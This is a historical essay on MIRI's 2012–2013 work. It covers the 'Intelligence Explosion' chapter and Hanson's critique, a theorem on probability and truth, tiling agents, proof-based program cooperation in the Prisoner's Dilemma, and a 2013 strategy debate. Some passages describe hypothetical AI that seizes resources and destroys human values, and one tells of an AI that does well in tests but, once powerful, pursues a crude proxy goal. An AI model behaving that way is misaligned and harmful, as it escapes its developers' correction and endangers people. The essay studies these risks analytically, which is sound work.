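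The claim is strongest for journals, where the institute had published nothing before 2012 and then published three or four articles in a year, depending on the date of the *Topoi* paper. This was a real change, and it addressed a complaint Muehlhauser had made in 2011. However, none of the articles solved an open problem in Friendly AI, and two of the three that MIRI dates to 2012 were about uploaded or digital minds. In December 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had published more than 30 research papers, which matches the 31 entries in the list up to that point, but nine of those had appeared only on its own website, including a bibliography.

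The total jumped again in 2013, but almost all the new entries were unrefereed reports and drafts, many of them mathematical. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser estimated that the year had produced about as much public Friendly AI research as all previous years together. Peer-reviewed publications fell from six in 2012 to four in 2013, so someone who judged the institute only by refereed papers would have thought its research was slowing.

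### "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"

The institute's main effort to present its case to academics was a chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon in the Springer book *Singularity Hypotheses*. They had put a preprint online by March 2012, about a year before the book came out. The institute and its associates contributed four of the book's twenty chapters, including a shortened version of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI.

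Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100, and that if they do, there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could do enormous good.

They supported the first claim without relying on a particular forecast, arguing that experts predict AI badly, so nobody should be confident that it is either near or far. They then listed things that could speed it up (cheaper computers, better algorithms, more data) or slow it down (an economic collapse, or a shortage of easy discoveries). The second claim rests on the advantages of software over brains. Programmers can copy a program, run it on faster hardware and edit it, and a machine good at AI research could do all of this to itself.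 On the third claim, they argued that machines with very different goals would still seek resources, because resources help with nearly any goal. An AI not designed to preserve what people value might therefore destroy it incidentally. They wanted work on safety to advance faster than work on more capable machines, and preferred AI systems with "a transparent design with a clearly definable utility function" (a precise measure of how good each outcome is).

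This supplied much of what Goertzel had asked for in 2010. Chalmers had also discussed the dangers of an intelligence explosion, but his three numbered premises were only about whether one would happen. Muehlhauser and Salamon made the danger one of their main claims. A reader of *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* called it one of the clearest and best-argued papers on the singularity.

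The editors printed a short response by Hanson, which the LessWrong post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reproduces in full. Hanson thought the worry expressed in the chapter had little to do with AI. He argued that human power has grown at an increasing rate throughout history, and that values have changed faster when power has grown faster. People therefore live alongside younger generations who are more powerful than they are and increasingly different from them. He quoted a passage from the chapter and replaced its references to machines with the word "descendants". The passage still made sense as a complaint that parents have always had about their children.

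Parents respond by trying to pass on their values, with modest success. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted much more certainty than that, and Hanson compared them to political totalitarians, who will give up economic growth to keep control of society. He called them "value totalitarians" because they would give up growth in power until they could be sure of controlling their descendants' values. He doubted that this could be done, since the transparent kind of AI would have to arrive early and work efficiently, and then either every team would have to choose good values or the first successful team would have to stop all the others. He disliked the concentration of power this would require but conceded that the approach deserved to be considered.

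According to a reply on the authors' behalf in the LessWrong post, calling a computer virus our descendant gives nobody a reason to treat it like a child, and Hanson needed to show that AGI would resemble descendants in the ways that matter. The reply also rejected the comparison with brainwashing, because designers have to give a machine some values, and choosing friendly ones is no more coercive than choosing unfriendly ones. A commenter added that human generations disagree about religion or about when killing is acceptable, but children do not usually have both the power and the wish to exterminate their parents.

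These replies seriously weaken the analogy. Muehlhauser and Salamon feared a machine that would kill people for their resources, which is a much larger disagreement than any between parents and children. Hanson's doubts about feasibility remain, because a team that knows how to build a safe AI still has to deal with competitors who don't.

Hanson's response was the kind of criticism that journals and academic books are supposed to attract, but he was not one of the new academic readers the institute hoped to reach. He had been debating Yudkowsky on these questions since 2008 and could have made the same points on his blog.

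The early citations came largely from the same circle. Muehlhauser and Helm, in another chapter of the same book, cited the paper for the view that giving an AI human goals may be the only lasting solution, and relied on it for some definitions. Yudkowsky recommended it in 2013 to readers who wanted a compact overview while they waited for Bostrom's book. MIRI's publication list links to Spanish, French and Italian translations. This suggests that the paper worked well as a standard introduction to the institute's views, but it doesn't show that AI researchers were using it.

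### MIRI's own verdict

MIRI came to much the same conclusion about its expository papers, which explain existing ideas clearly. In his April 2013 strategy, published as MIRI (2013), Muehlhauser called them highly useful because thousands of people read them on the institute's website and staff sent them to dozens of contacts each month, not because many people found them in academic journals or books. By that account, the papers would have been nearly as useful without a publisher, though peer review may have improved them and made some people more willing to start reading.

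He was unsure that more papers "of the kind we can easily purchase" would be worth much, with Bostrom's book and a long survey by Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy already in preparation. Good new research on strategy was hard to buy at any price. Few people had the knowledge and ability to do it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had written up most of the earlier analysis. MIRI therefore planned to spend little on expository work in 2013 and to put most of its research budget into mathematics.

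MIRI nevertheless published a good deal of strategic and expository research in 2013. Muehlhauser's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists four papers on MIRI's own website, four aimed at journals, 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts, in addition to the Springer chapters. He thought these had largely met their goals, but he had no measurements beyond web traffic and relied on his own impressions and a few conversations with people who followed the research closely.

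Interviews impressed him most. Each took only a few hours of staff time, compared with 5 to 25 hours for a short blog post and 10 to 60 for a long one, and many led to useful relationships with specialists. An interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had about 13,500 page views, almost four times as many as Yudkowsky's 93-page report on the intelligence explosion, although the report's figure excludes PDF downloads.

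He also decided that explaining old ideas was usually a better use of time than researching new ones. MIRI and the Oxford institute still had an unusually large backlog of finished strategic work that nobody had explained clearly, as he had said of the institute's papers in 2011. He wanted to ask intelligent critics what they found unconvincing, write papers that addressed their objections, and then check whether they had changed their minds. Experienced professors were not yet "knocking down our door" to ask what they should write, but many graduate students were, so he planned to publish short descriptions of projects for them.

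## The November 2012 workshop and its theorem on truth and probability

The institute's paid writers mostly explained or surveyed existing ideas. In November 2012, the institute tried a different approach, in which four people isolated themselves for a week to work on one problem. They produced a theorem that any trained mathematician could check. Muehlhauser then decided to spend the 2013 research budget on mathematics.

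The workshop ran from 11 to 18 November 2012, shortly before the Singularity Institute changed its name. MIRI (2013) lists the participants as Yudkowsky, Christiano, Herreshoff and Barasz. Herreshoff and Barasz worked at Google. None of the four had a doctorate, though Christiano was working on one in theoretical computer science at Berkeley.

Yudkowsky described the week in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Christiano arrived with an idea for getting around a famous limit on what a formal language can express about itself, by using probability in place of truth. The group spent the week proving that one version after another either failed or would not help a self-modifying AI. A version that looked as if it might work emerged a day after the workshop was supposed to end. Yudkowsky thought they would have stopped at another batch of impossibility results if they had not been convinced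 that a rational agent ought to be able to do this somehow.

They wrote up the result as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* and released a first draft in March 2013.

### What Tarski ruled out

In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences if it is rich enough to describe them. Basic arithmetic is rich enough because logicians can give every sentence a number, so that a statement about sentences becomes a statement about numbers. They can also use this numbering to construct sentences that refer to themselves.

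Suppose a language had a predicate "true" that applied to all its true sentences and no others. Someone could then construct the liar sentence L, "L is not true". If L is true, then it describes itself correctly, so it is not true. If L is not true, then it still describes itself correctly, so it is true. Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so the language cannot have such a predicate.

Logicians deal with this problem in several ways. The most popular is a hierarchy of languages, in which each language can define truth only for those below it. Another is to treat L as neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors found the second approach unsatisfying, for reasons that MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes from their draft. Such a language has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and there is no limit to how many sentences are. People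 studying self-reference also lose many useful statements along with the paradoxes.

### Probabilities for sentences

Christiano's alternative was to give every sentence φ a probability, P(φ). These probabilities must first be "coherent", meaning that they fit together. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a section-by-section guide to the draft, explains coherence in terms of models, which are mathematical structures in which every sentence of the language is either true or false. Each model, or group of models, gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true.

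For example, suppose models in which sentences A and B are both true have a total weight of 0.4. Those with only A true have 0.2, those with only B true have 0.3, and those with neither have 0.1. Then P(A) is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and P(B) is 0.7. The draft also described coherence by three rules:

1. Every sentence that is true by logic alone has probability 1.
2. Every contradiction has probability 0.
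3. P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any sentences φ and ψ.

The probabilities must also be accurate about themselves. The authors added a symbol for P to the language, so that it contains sentences such as "0.2 < P(φ) < 0.4". They then required that, for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

P(φ) is the actual probability of φ when it appears outside the quotation marks, but inside them it is part of a sentence that has its own probability. If the actual probability of φ is 0.3, a reasoner who uses P must be certain that it lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and also between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but does not have to be certain that it is exactly 0.3. Christiano would have preferred to allow exact statements, but considered giving them up a modest sacrifice. He pointed out that he never relies on two decimal numbers being exactly equal when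 he writes code.

### A sentence about its own probability

The nearest equivalent of the liar is the sentence G, which is "P(G) < 1". Suppose its probability were less than 1, say 0.8. Since 0.8 lies between −1 and 1, the sentence "−1 < P(G) < 1" must have probability 1 under the requirement. That sentence implies G, so G must also have probability 1, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out every other value below 1, so P(G) must equal 1.

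This looks like a serious problem. G is now false, because its probability is 1 rather than less than 1, yet a reasoner who uses P is certain of it. If the reasoner also had to be certain that P(G) is exactly 1, there would be a contradiction, because G would then have probability 0 as well as 1.

The strict inequalities prevent this. The requirement covers only intervals with 1 strictly inside, such as 0.99 to 1.01 or 0.9999 to 1.0001. Every such interval also contains numbers slightly below 1, so the reasoner can be certain that P(G) lies in all of them and still be certain that P(G) is less than 1. If the requirement used "≤" instead of "<", it would also cover the interval from 1 to 1, and the reasoner would have to be certain that P(G) = 1.

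No ordinary number is less than 1 but greater than 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 and so on forever. But the models may contain infinitesimals, which are positive quantities smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, and in those models P(G) is less than 1 by an infinitesimal. The reasoner is therefore wrong about P(G), but by less than any measurable amount.

Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, worked through almost the same example and worried that a false sentence had probability 1. Christiano agreed that it did, and replied that P can be wrong about itself by an infinitesimal amount.

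### Why such an assignment exists

The authors used a fixed-point theorem to show that the requirement can be met for all sentences at once. The theorem guarantees that, under certain conditions, some point is matched with itself.

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If you assign it 20%, an accurate description of your beliefs makes it certainly true, so you should assign it 100%. If you assign it 40%, an accurate description makes it certainly false, so you should assign it 0%. Both assignments are therefore inconsistent. But if you assign it exactly 30%, the requirement leaves open whether your probability is a tiny bit above or below 30%, so the sentence can have any probability from 0% to 100%, including 30%. Yudkowsky's imagined reasoner sees about a 30% chance that its probability is a tiny bit under 30% and a 70%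 chance that it is a tiny bit over.

The full proof does this for all sentences at once. It starts with all the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to some chosen set of axioms, such as those of standard set theory. It matches each assignment P with all the assignments that give probability 1 to every statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b" that is true of P. The proof must then show that some assignment is matched with itself.

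Kakutani's fixed-point theorem supplies one if several conditions hold. The average of two coherent assignments must be coherent, and it is. Each P must be matched with at least one assignment, which any model of the axioms provides if the symbol P stands for the actual assignment P. The matches must also hold in the limit. If a sequence of assignments approaches P, and P(φ) is strictly between *a* and *b*, then assignments late in the sequence also put φ strictly between *a* and *b*. The assignments matched with them therefore give probability 1 to the corresponding statement, and so does the limit of those matched assignments. With "≤", this step would fail, because P(φ) could lie exactly on the edge of an interval while every assignment in the sequence put φ just outside it. Yudkowsky said the group had tried that version "a fair bit" without success.

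### What an AI could do with it

Yudkowsky wanted to know how an AI could rewrite its own code many times while keeping the same goals. In an October 2013 conversation that MIRI published, he called each self-modification "a potentially critical failure" and wanted the part of the AI that approved such changes to be about as reliable as a mathematical proof.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that a consistent system of mathematics strong enough to do arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. It can prove this only for weaker systems. In the most obvious design, an AI that had to prove its successor trustworthy would therefore have to give it weaker mathematics than its own, and that successor would have to do the same to the next. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI which used probabilities could trust an equally strong successor if it accepted a tiny error.

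Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable probability function P exists but not how to find one, and no computer program could calculate it. P has to assign 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every sentence that arithmetic refutes. As a commenter explained, a program that always gives an answer cannot even assign more than ½ to all the theorems and less than ½ to all the refuted sentences. An AI could at best approximate P.

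The requirement holds for every sentence, but a reasoner who uses P cannot believe that it does. Take the single case "if P(G) < 1, then P("P(G) < 1") = 1". The reasoner is certain that P(G) is less than 1. If this case were also true, "P(G) < 1" would have probability 1. But that sentence is G, so P(G) would equal 1, which is a contradiction. The reasoner must therefore give probability 0 to the case and to the general rule that includes it. An AI could not use this rule to approve a successor because "all its beliefs about its own beliefs are accurate". The draft left open whether some weaker rule could be both true of P and believed by a reasoner who uses P.

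The computer scientist Gary Drescher found that an agent can meet the requirement and still choose the worse of two options. Let G now be the sentence "P(G) < 0.1", which must have probability 0.1. An agent can choose option A, which pays 10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, or option B, which pays 5. A is worth 9 on average, so the agent should take it. But the requirement allows an assignment of probabilities in which the agent is practically certain to choose B, and in which G is more than 50% likely in the extremely unlikely case that it chooses A. Under that assignment A is worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B, as it expected to. Fallenstein, one of the research associates, had run into similar trouble and concluded that the requirement was too weak to control what an agent believes about actions it never takes, which is a serious gap in a theory meant for agents that reason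 about themselves.

Yudkowsky acknowledged much of this when he announced the draft. He wrote that the Löb problem was not solved, and that a solution would need a computable version of the theory and a worked example of an agent using it to modify itself. He was bolder about the mathematics, which he called "a possible fundamental triumph over Tarski's theorem". MIRI's announcement called it a loophole, which is more accurate, because Tarski's theorem still holds and P measures probability, not truth. The paper concludes, reasonably I think, that Tarski's obstacle arises, in a sense, only because complete certainty requires infinite precision, and that people can get past the liar paradox if they accept an infinitesimal error.

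They had also hoped to apply the idea to set theory. Early in March 2013, MIRI reported that the method allowed a probabilistic set theory in which any describable collection counts as a set, a rule that leads to contradictions in ordinary logic. Later that month, Yudkowsky wrote of "whispers" of such a theory and warned that it could easily not work out. MIRI promised a second paper on the subject, but it seems never to have appeared.

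### Readers check the draft

The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote about the draft on Google+, where 26 people reshared his post, and then published a longer article on his blog. A LessWrong commenter said that the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers seemed interested too. De Blanc's 2009 proof had been just as easy to check but had not attracted similar attention.

Yudkowsky asked for feedback in the comments under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, and readers soon found mistakes. The paper used L for the original language and L′ for the language with the symbol P added. As printed, its main theorem applied only to sentences of L, and a reader noticed that this made it trivial, because giving every sentence of L a probability of 0 or 1 would satisfy it. The proof already covered L′, so the theorem only needed a missing ′ restored. Another reader pointed out that Kakutani's original theorem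 is for finite-dimensional spaces, while this proof needs one dimension for every sentence. Later mathematicians had extended the theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, so the proof needed a different citation and a check of a few more conditions. Fallenstein offered a cleaner version of one step, and Christiano adopted it.

The three rules for coherence also had a gap. Baez had thought that the rule about contradictions was unnecessary. Readers of the *Walkthrough* worked out that it would be unnecessary if logically equivalent sentences always had the same probability. But they could not derive this condition from the rules as written, which do not connect P(A and B) with P(B and A). Adding the condition as a separate rule solves the problem.

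None of these mistakes threatened the result. The exchange resembled good refereeing, except that it took days instead of months and anyone could read it. Readers who doubted a step could work through it themselves, so they did not need to ask who had a degree. Readers of Yudkowsky's earlier essays had rarely been able to settle an argument with him this way.

Abram Demski, who was working on similar ideas, raised a more philosophical objection. The requirement runs in only one direction, from the actual probability to beliefs about it, and he noted that existing theories of truth can already keep one half of Tarski's condition by giving up the other. Christiano replied that a version of the other half follows automatically. If "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b" has any probability above 0, then P(φ) does lie between *a* and *b*, inclusive. Demski accepted this.

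One commenter wrote that the result and the interest from mathematicians had considerably increased his confidence that MIRI's people could produce "original, valuable, solid math results". His confidence that MIRI would succeed in its mission had also risen but was "still pretty low". Another, who had never expected the organisation to deliver anything scientifically noteworthy, was impressed but did not find it obvious that the work had anything to do with AI safety.

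I think both were right to separate the two questions. A correct proof shows that its authors can do mathematics, and Karnofsky had asked for evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that their problem matters for AI. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher whom MIRI had listed for its next workshop in April 2013, told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that October that he disagreed that reflection was "well-acknowledged to be an important problem in AI". He also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for making AI safe.

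### From the draft to *Logical Induction*

Christiano went on developing the result, and MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) announced a video of the talk he gave on it at Harvard on 15 October. Muehlhauser said that month that Christiano was writing a version for a journal, but it never came out. In 2014, *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* still described the paper as a preprint. A count of refereed publications therefore leaves out the best piece of mathematics the organisation had produced by then.

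A few specialists still took up the draft. Catrin Campbell-Moore, a logician in Munich, cited it in *How to express self-referential probability*, which appeared in a logic journal in 2015. She extended a well-known theory in which the liar sentence is neither true nor false, an approach that Christiano's group had found unsatisfying. In her theory, some sentences have no exact probability, only a range that may be as wide as 0 to 1. Campbell-Moore had been on MIRI's list for a workshop in Oxford in November 2013, so her citation is not evidence that the draft spread without MIRI's help. Baez was on the list for the next workshop, and *Results from MIRI's December workshop* recommended his blog post as an introduction to the material covered there.

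The lack of a computable version took longer to address. A real reasoner cannot work out every consequence of its axioms at once, so it needs sensible probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Christiano wrote a long report on this problem in 2014. Eisenstat (2015), in *MIRIxUW workshop report*, describes a small reading group working through it.

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI made the main advance in their 2016 paper *Logical Induction*. They treated probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is proved and nothing if it is refuted. They required that no trader using a reasonably fast program could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss, and they gave an algorithm for setting prices that meet this requirement.

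The market handles self-reference much as Christiano's P does. For example, it might trade a new sentence each day that reads "today's price of this sentence is below 30 cents". If the prices kept falling well below 30 cents, the sentences would be true, and a trader could get rich by buying them. If the prices stayed well above 30 cents, the sentences would be false, and a trader could get rich by selling them. The prices therefore approach 30 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that the market eventually prices sentences about its own current prices accurately, within a small margin of error. The 2013 draft had an infinitesimal error but gave no way to calculate P. Their method has an ordinary error that shrinks over time, and a computer could in principle run it, though far too slowly for practical use. They presented a shorter version of the work at a refereed conference on reasoning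 and knowledge in 2017.

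## The mathematical workshops of 2013 and how they were judged

The November 2012 theorem came shortly before the Singularity Institute changed its name. In December the institute announced that Singularity University, a separate organisation that ran courses on new technology, had bought the Singularity Summit. The institute agreed to find a new name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. CFAR had already taken over the rationality training. Most of the proceeds from the sale went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". Muehlhauser told donors that twelve years of building a movement had produced enough supporters and potential researchers, and that it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

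Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the institute spent most of its time on things other than its stated aim. By 2013 it had only research left, and Muehlhauser spent the first three months of the year deciding what kind to do, with advice from more than twenty outsiders. He cut back on public outreach, partly because Bostrom's institute and a new centre at Cambridge were doing it with the prestige of famous universities.

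MIRI divided the open questions about Friendly AI into mathematics problems, which could be stated precisely, and philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, which were still too confusing for that. Muehlhauser hoped to turn the philosophy problems into mathematics over time, as Claude Shannon had done by defining "information" mathematically. He also expected academics to take more interest in the mathematics problems. A paper on AI risk strategy rests on several assumptions that other researchers may reject, but a mathematician can understand a precise problem quickly and may enjoy it without caring about AI.

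The new strategy answered critics of the staff's credentials better than it answered people like Steinhardt, who doubted that the problems mattered for AI.

### How a workshop ran

MIRI could not afford many researchers and did not yet know whom to hire. A week-long workshop with four to eight people cost about $5,000, a third of what the Visiting Fellows programme had cost each month in early 2011. Muehlhauser could therefore try out different people, topics and group sizes before offering anyone a salary.

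In March 2013 he posted a list of recommended courses online for people who wanted to take part, and in June he added an application form. By the end of the year 227 people had applied, not counting spam and hopeless cases. He judged 60 of them promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI.

Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on the open problems. Some visitors came only for the first day, among them Hannes Leitgeb, a philosopher and logician in Munich. The participants then worked on the problems together, and afterwards some of them wrote up whatever had survived, usually as a report on MIRI's website or a blog post. MIRI gives these details of the year's five meetings:

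| Workshop | People | Length | Main topics and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 12 | 3 weeks | As many problems as possible. Most progress on probability and truth, cooperation between programs, and self-modifying agents |
| July | 8 | 1 week | Self-modifying agents, and reasoning without knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. One main result, in a blog post by Abram Demski |
| September | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory. New test problems and some progress on making existing ideas precise |
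| November (Oxford) | 11 | 1 week | Same topics as July. Ideas that fed into the December workshop |
| December | 13 | 1 week | Same topics again. Seven technical reports |

Only five of the twelve attendees stayed for all three weeks of the April meeting, but Muehlhauser thought it had produced more progress per day than the July meeting.

The 55 places went to 35 researchers, because many people came more than once. Fifteen had doctorates, nine in mathematics and four in computer science. In late 2011, nobody on the institute's staff had a doctorate. But only three of the 35 held a university post at the level of assistant professor or above, and almost all were under thirty and had few publications. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people, who would know the related results and how to write for peer review.

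The workshops were good for recruiting. Muehlhauser expected to hire two of the participants in the first half of 2014. One participant, Nate Soares, had brought his mathematics up to the necessary standard using textbooks on MIRI's list. He joined the staff in 2014 and was running the organisation by 2016. MIRI needed such recruits because only one of its five full-time employees at the end of 2013, Yudkowsky, was a researcher. Muehlhauser defended this ratio by arguing that good administrators are easier to find than good researchers, and can spare researchers the teaching and grant-writing that take up much of a professor's time.

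The workshops did less to start a new field. Muehlhauser had hoped that participants would continue the research on their own, but fewer did than he expected. When he approached leading researchers, their most common complaint was that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or was too badly explained to be worth the effort to understand.

He also wrote that, if unpublished work counted, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress between 2000 and 2012 than MIRI and its workshops had made in 2013, a claim no outsider could check.

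### Trusting a successor

Yudkowsky brought a draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* to the April workshop, revised it heavily as a result, and published it with Herreshoff in June. An agent "tiles" if it builds successors that share its important properties, and they do the same in turn, like a pattern repeating across a floor.

Imagine a machine that runs a chemical plant. It acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, using a fixed system of mathematics called T. It is considering whether to switch on a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. It would like to reason as follows:

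1. The successor will open a valve only if it has a proof in T that opening the valve is safe.
2. So if the successor opens the valve, T proves that opening it is safe.
3. So opening the valve is safe.

The third step assumes that what T proves about the valve is true. People who trust T would accept this, but the machine can use only what T itself proves. Löb's theorem says that, for any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S. T can therefore prove this kind of assumption only for statements it can already prove. If T proved it for every statement, including "0 = 1", then T would prove that 0 = 1, and the machine could prove that any action was safe.

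The machine could wait and check each of the successor's proofs before the valve opened, but then there would be little point in building a faster successor. It could also start with a system stronger than T and give each successor a weaker system than its own, but a machine that began with five extra layers of trust would have none left after five rewrites.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two ways around the difficulty, both strange. One uses an endless series of systems, in which system number *n* trusts the next as long as *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. The first system can confirm this condition for any particular *n* but cannot prove it for all *n* at once, which keeps it from trusting itself and becoming inconsistent. However, it also implies that set theory is contradictory.

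Fallenstein devised the other, which gives the machine an unknown number *k*. As long as *k* is above zero, each generation can trust the next, with *k* reduced by one. A designer can make *k* as large as they like, but the machine has no information about its size. It is also unclear what believing in *k* would mean.

The paper showed that Löb's theorem leaves some room for a machine to trust an equally strong successor, which many people who know the theorem would have doubted. It did not recommend either set of beliefs, and nobody would want a real AI to hold them. The paper stayed on MIRI's own website, and LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Tiling Agents* still links to it there. At least one established mathematician built on it. Nik Weaver of Washington University in St. Louis, who had visited the first day of a workshop, wrote a follow-up paper proposing a different kind of logic for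 such agents.

### Two programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem makes it harder to design a machine that can trust its successor, but it helps two programs trust each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose that both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so most game theorists expect both to defect and get 1 each.

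In this version the players are programs, and each can read the other's source code before it chooses. Game theorists had already designed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Nobody can exploit it, but the cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a harmless comment to one copy's code makes the other defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to predict its move, but if the opponent does the same, each simulates the other forever.

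FairBot avoids both problems. It searches for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. It will never cooperate with an opponent that defects against it unless arithmetic proves something false.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.

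1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so B is true.
2. If B has a proof, the first FairBot will find it and cooperate, so A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. Arithmetic can prove step 3, because it follows from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".
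5. Each FairBot finds the proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

Mutual defection looks just as consistent at first. But a FairBot defects only if its search fails, and Löb's theorem guarantees that the search succeeds. The FairBots' rules establish "if this has a proof, it is true" for "A and B", whereas the chemical plant's machine had no way to establish it for the relevant actions.

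Slepnev, an unpaid research associate at the institute, had proved this first in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues printed his proof with his permission. They showed that the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different systems of logic, within limits.

FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The unconditional cooperator fails that test, so PrudentBot defects against it, but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. The second proof needs slightly stronger mathematics, because showing that FairBot defects against a constant defector requires showing that arithmetic does not prove the falsehood that the defector cooperates,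 and arithmetic cannot prove that about itself. The group also looked for a best possible program of this type, but found that several natural definitions of "best" did not work.

The proofs assume programs that can search for an unlimited time. *Robust Cooperation* mentions that logicians know versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and the 2016 paper on bounded agents worked out such a version in detail. The proofs also assume complete access to the other party's source code, which people rarely have, so the result applies best to software and has little bearing on human bargaining.

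MIRI circulated a draft of the paper in 2013. The paper went onto arXiv in January 2014, and a shorter version appeared at an AAAI workshop that summer. Academics could easily see where it fit because it traced its problem through game theory back to the 1960s. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) used FairBot under another name and generalised PrudentBot. I think the earlier paper was the most successful of the 2013 papers by ordinary academic standards, since specialists could see what it added and use it.

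Muehlhauser found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. Wolfgang Spohn had written on similar decision theories in 2003, and Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the change is an improvement. Muehlhauser did not think these writers had solved MIRI's problems, but he concluded that its research did not have to look alien to universities. He had told Yudkowsky the same about *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* two years earlier.

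### The October 2013 conversation

On 27 October, Karnofsky brought Steinhardt and Amodei to a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about the new strategy. He said the three of them often agreed that MIRI was doing the wrong thing, but that he didn't really know what it was doing or why. MIRI published the transcript.

Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so he planned to gather people who could map out the theory and to find the money to pay them. He wanted the workshops to produce researchers, and did not expect to hand a finished result to some careless AI project thirty years later. Muehlhauser thought that technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategic ones did, and that those people might then think about strategy too. He also expected to learn things from trying to design a Friendly AI that nobody could learn "from a philosopher's chair".

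Steinhardt then discovered that he had misunderstood the purpose of the tiling work. He had assumed Yudkowsky considered Löb's theorem a real obstacle to safe AI, if perhaps a small one, but Yudkowsky replied that a real AI might never run into it. Yudkowsky valued the problem because it was "crisp enough that other people can work on" it, unlike almost everything else in the subject. This is a reasonable way to train researchers, but it makes the papers hard to judge, because Yudkowsky did not promise that the tiling paper would make AI safer.

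Karnofsky's main concern was that the problem was far too hard for a team that Yudkowsky had picked and trained. He wanted a large academic field, like string theory, working on it. To get one, he said, MIRI should talk to Steinhardt's colleagues in AI, and worry less about attracting "whatever academics we can get to pay attention". Muehlhauser was puzzled, since he thought of his job largely as engaging academics, and Yudkowsky had just lectured at MIT. They disagreed more about which academics to approach and what to ask of them than about whether to engage academics at all.

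Yudkowsky doubted that academics would do well even if they were interested. He said that people who proposed ways to make AI Friendly hardly ever tried to break their own proposals, as any computer security expert would. Karnofsky thought that was because they had not taken the subject seriously yet, and that standards would rise once it became a proper field. Amodei objected that the argument was circular, because Yudkowsky was using his own judgements about Friendly AI to show that he was unusually good at it. Amodei asked for an example from another subject, but Yudkowsky gave none. He said he was reporting what he saw and had no theory that he was special.

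Steinhardt and Yudkowsky also disagreed about proof. Steinhardt suspected that a complicated system would need statistical guarantees, based on how it behaves in tests, more than formal ones. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only in conditions like those of the test. He imagined an AI that had made people happy 10,000 times by making them smile. Once it became powerful enough to cover everything in smiley faces, it would do that instead, and its earlier record would be worthless. Steinhardt and Amodei doubted that anything with such a crude goal would become that powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fully understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers would have misunderstood its goal.

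I find his warning about new conditions convincing, but it does not show that mathematical logic is the remedy. He called logic poorly suited to describing the world outside the machine, and wanted proofs mainly for the part of an AI that approves changes to itself.

A short exchange between Yudkowsky and Steinhardt supports Karnofsky's advice to spend more time with AI researchers. Yudkowsky said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky was thinking of an older style of research that had celebrated not knowing how the networks worked, and he knew about some of the newer networks. Still, Yudkowsky, who chose MIRI's research problems, had not noticed that neural networks were about to take over the field.

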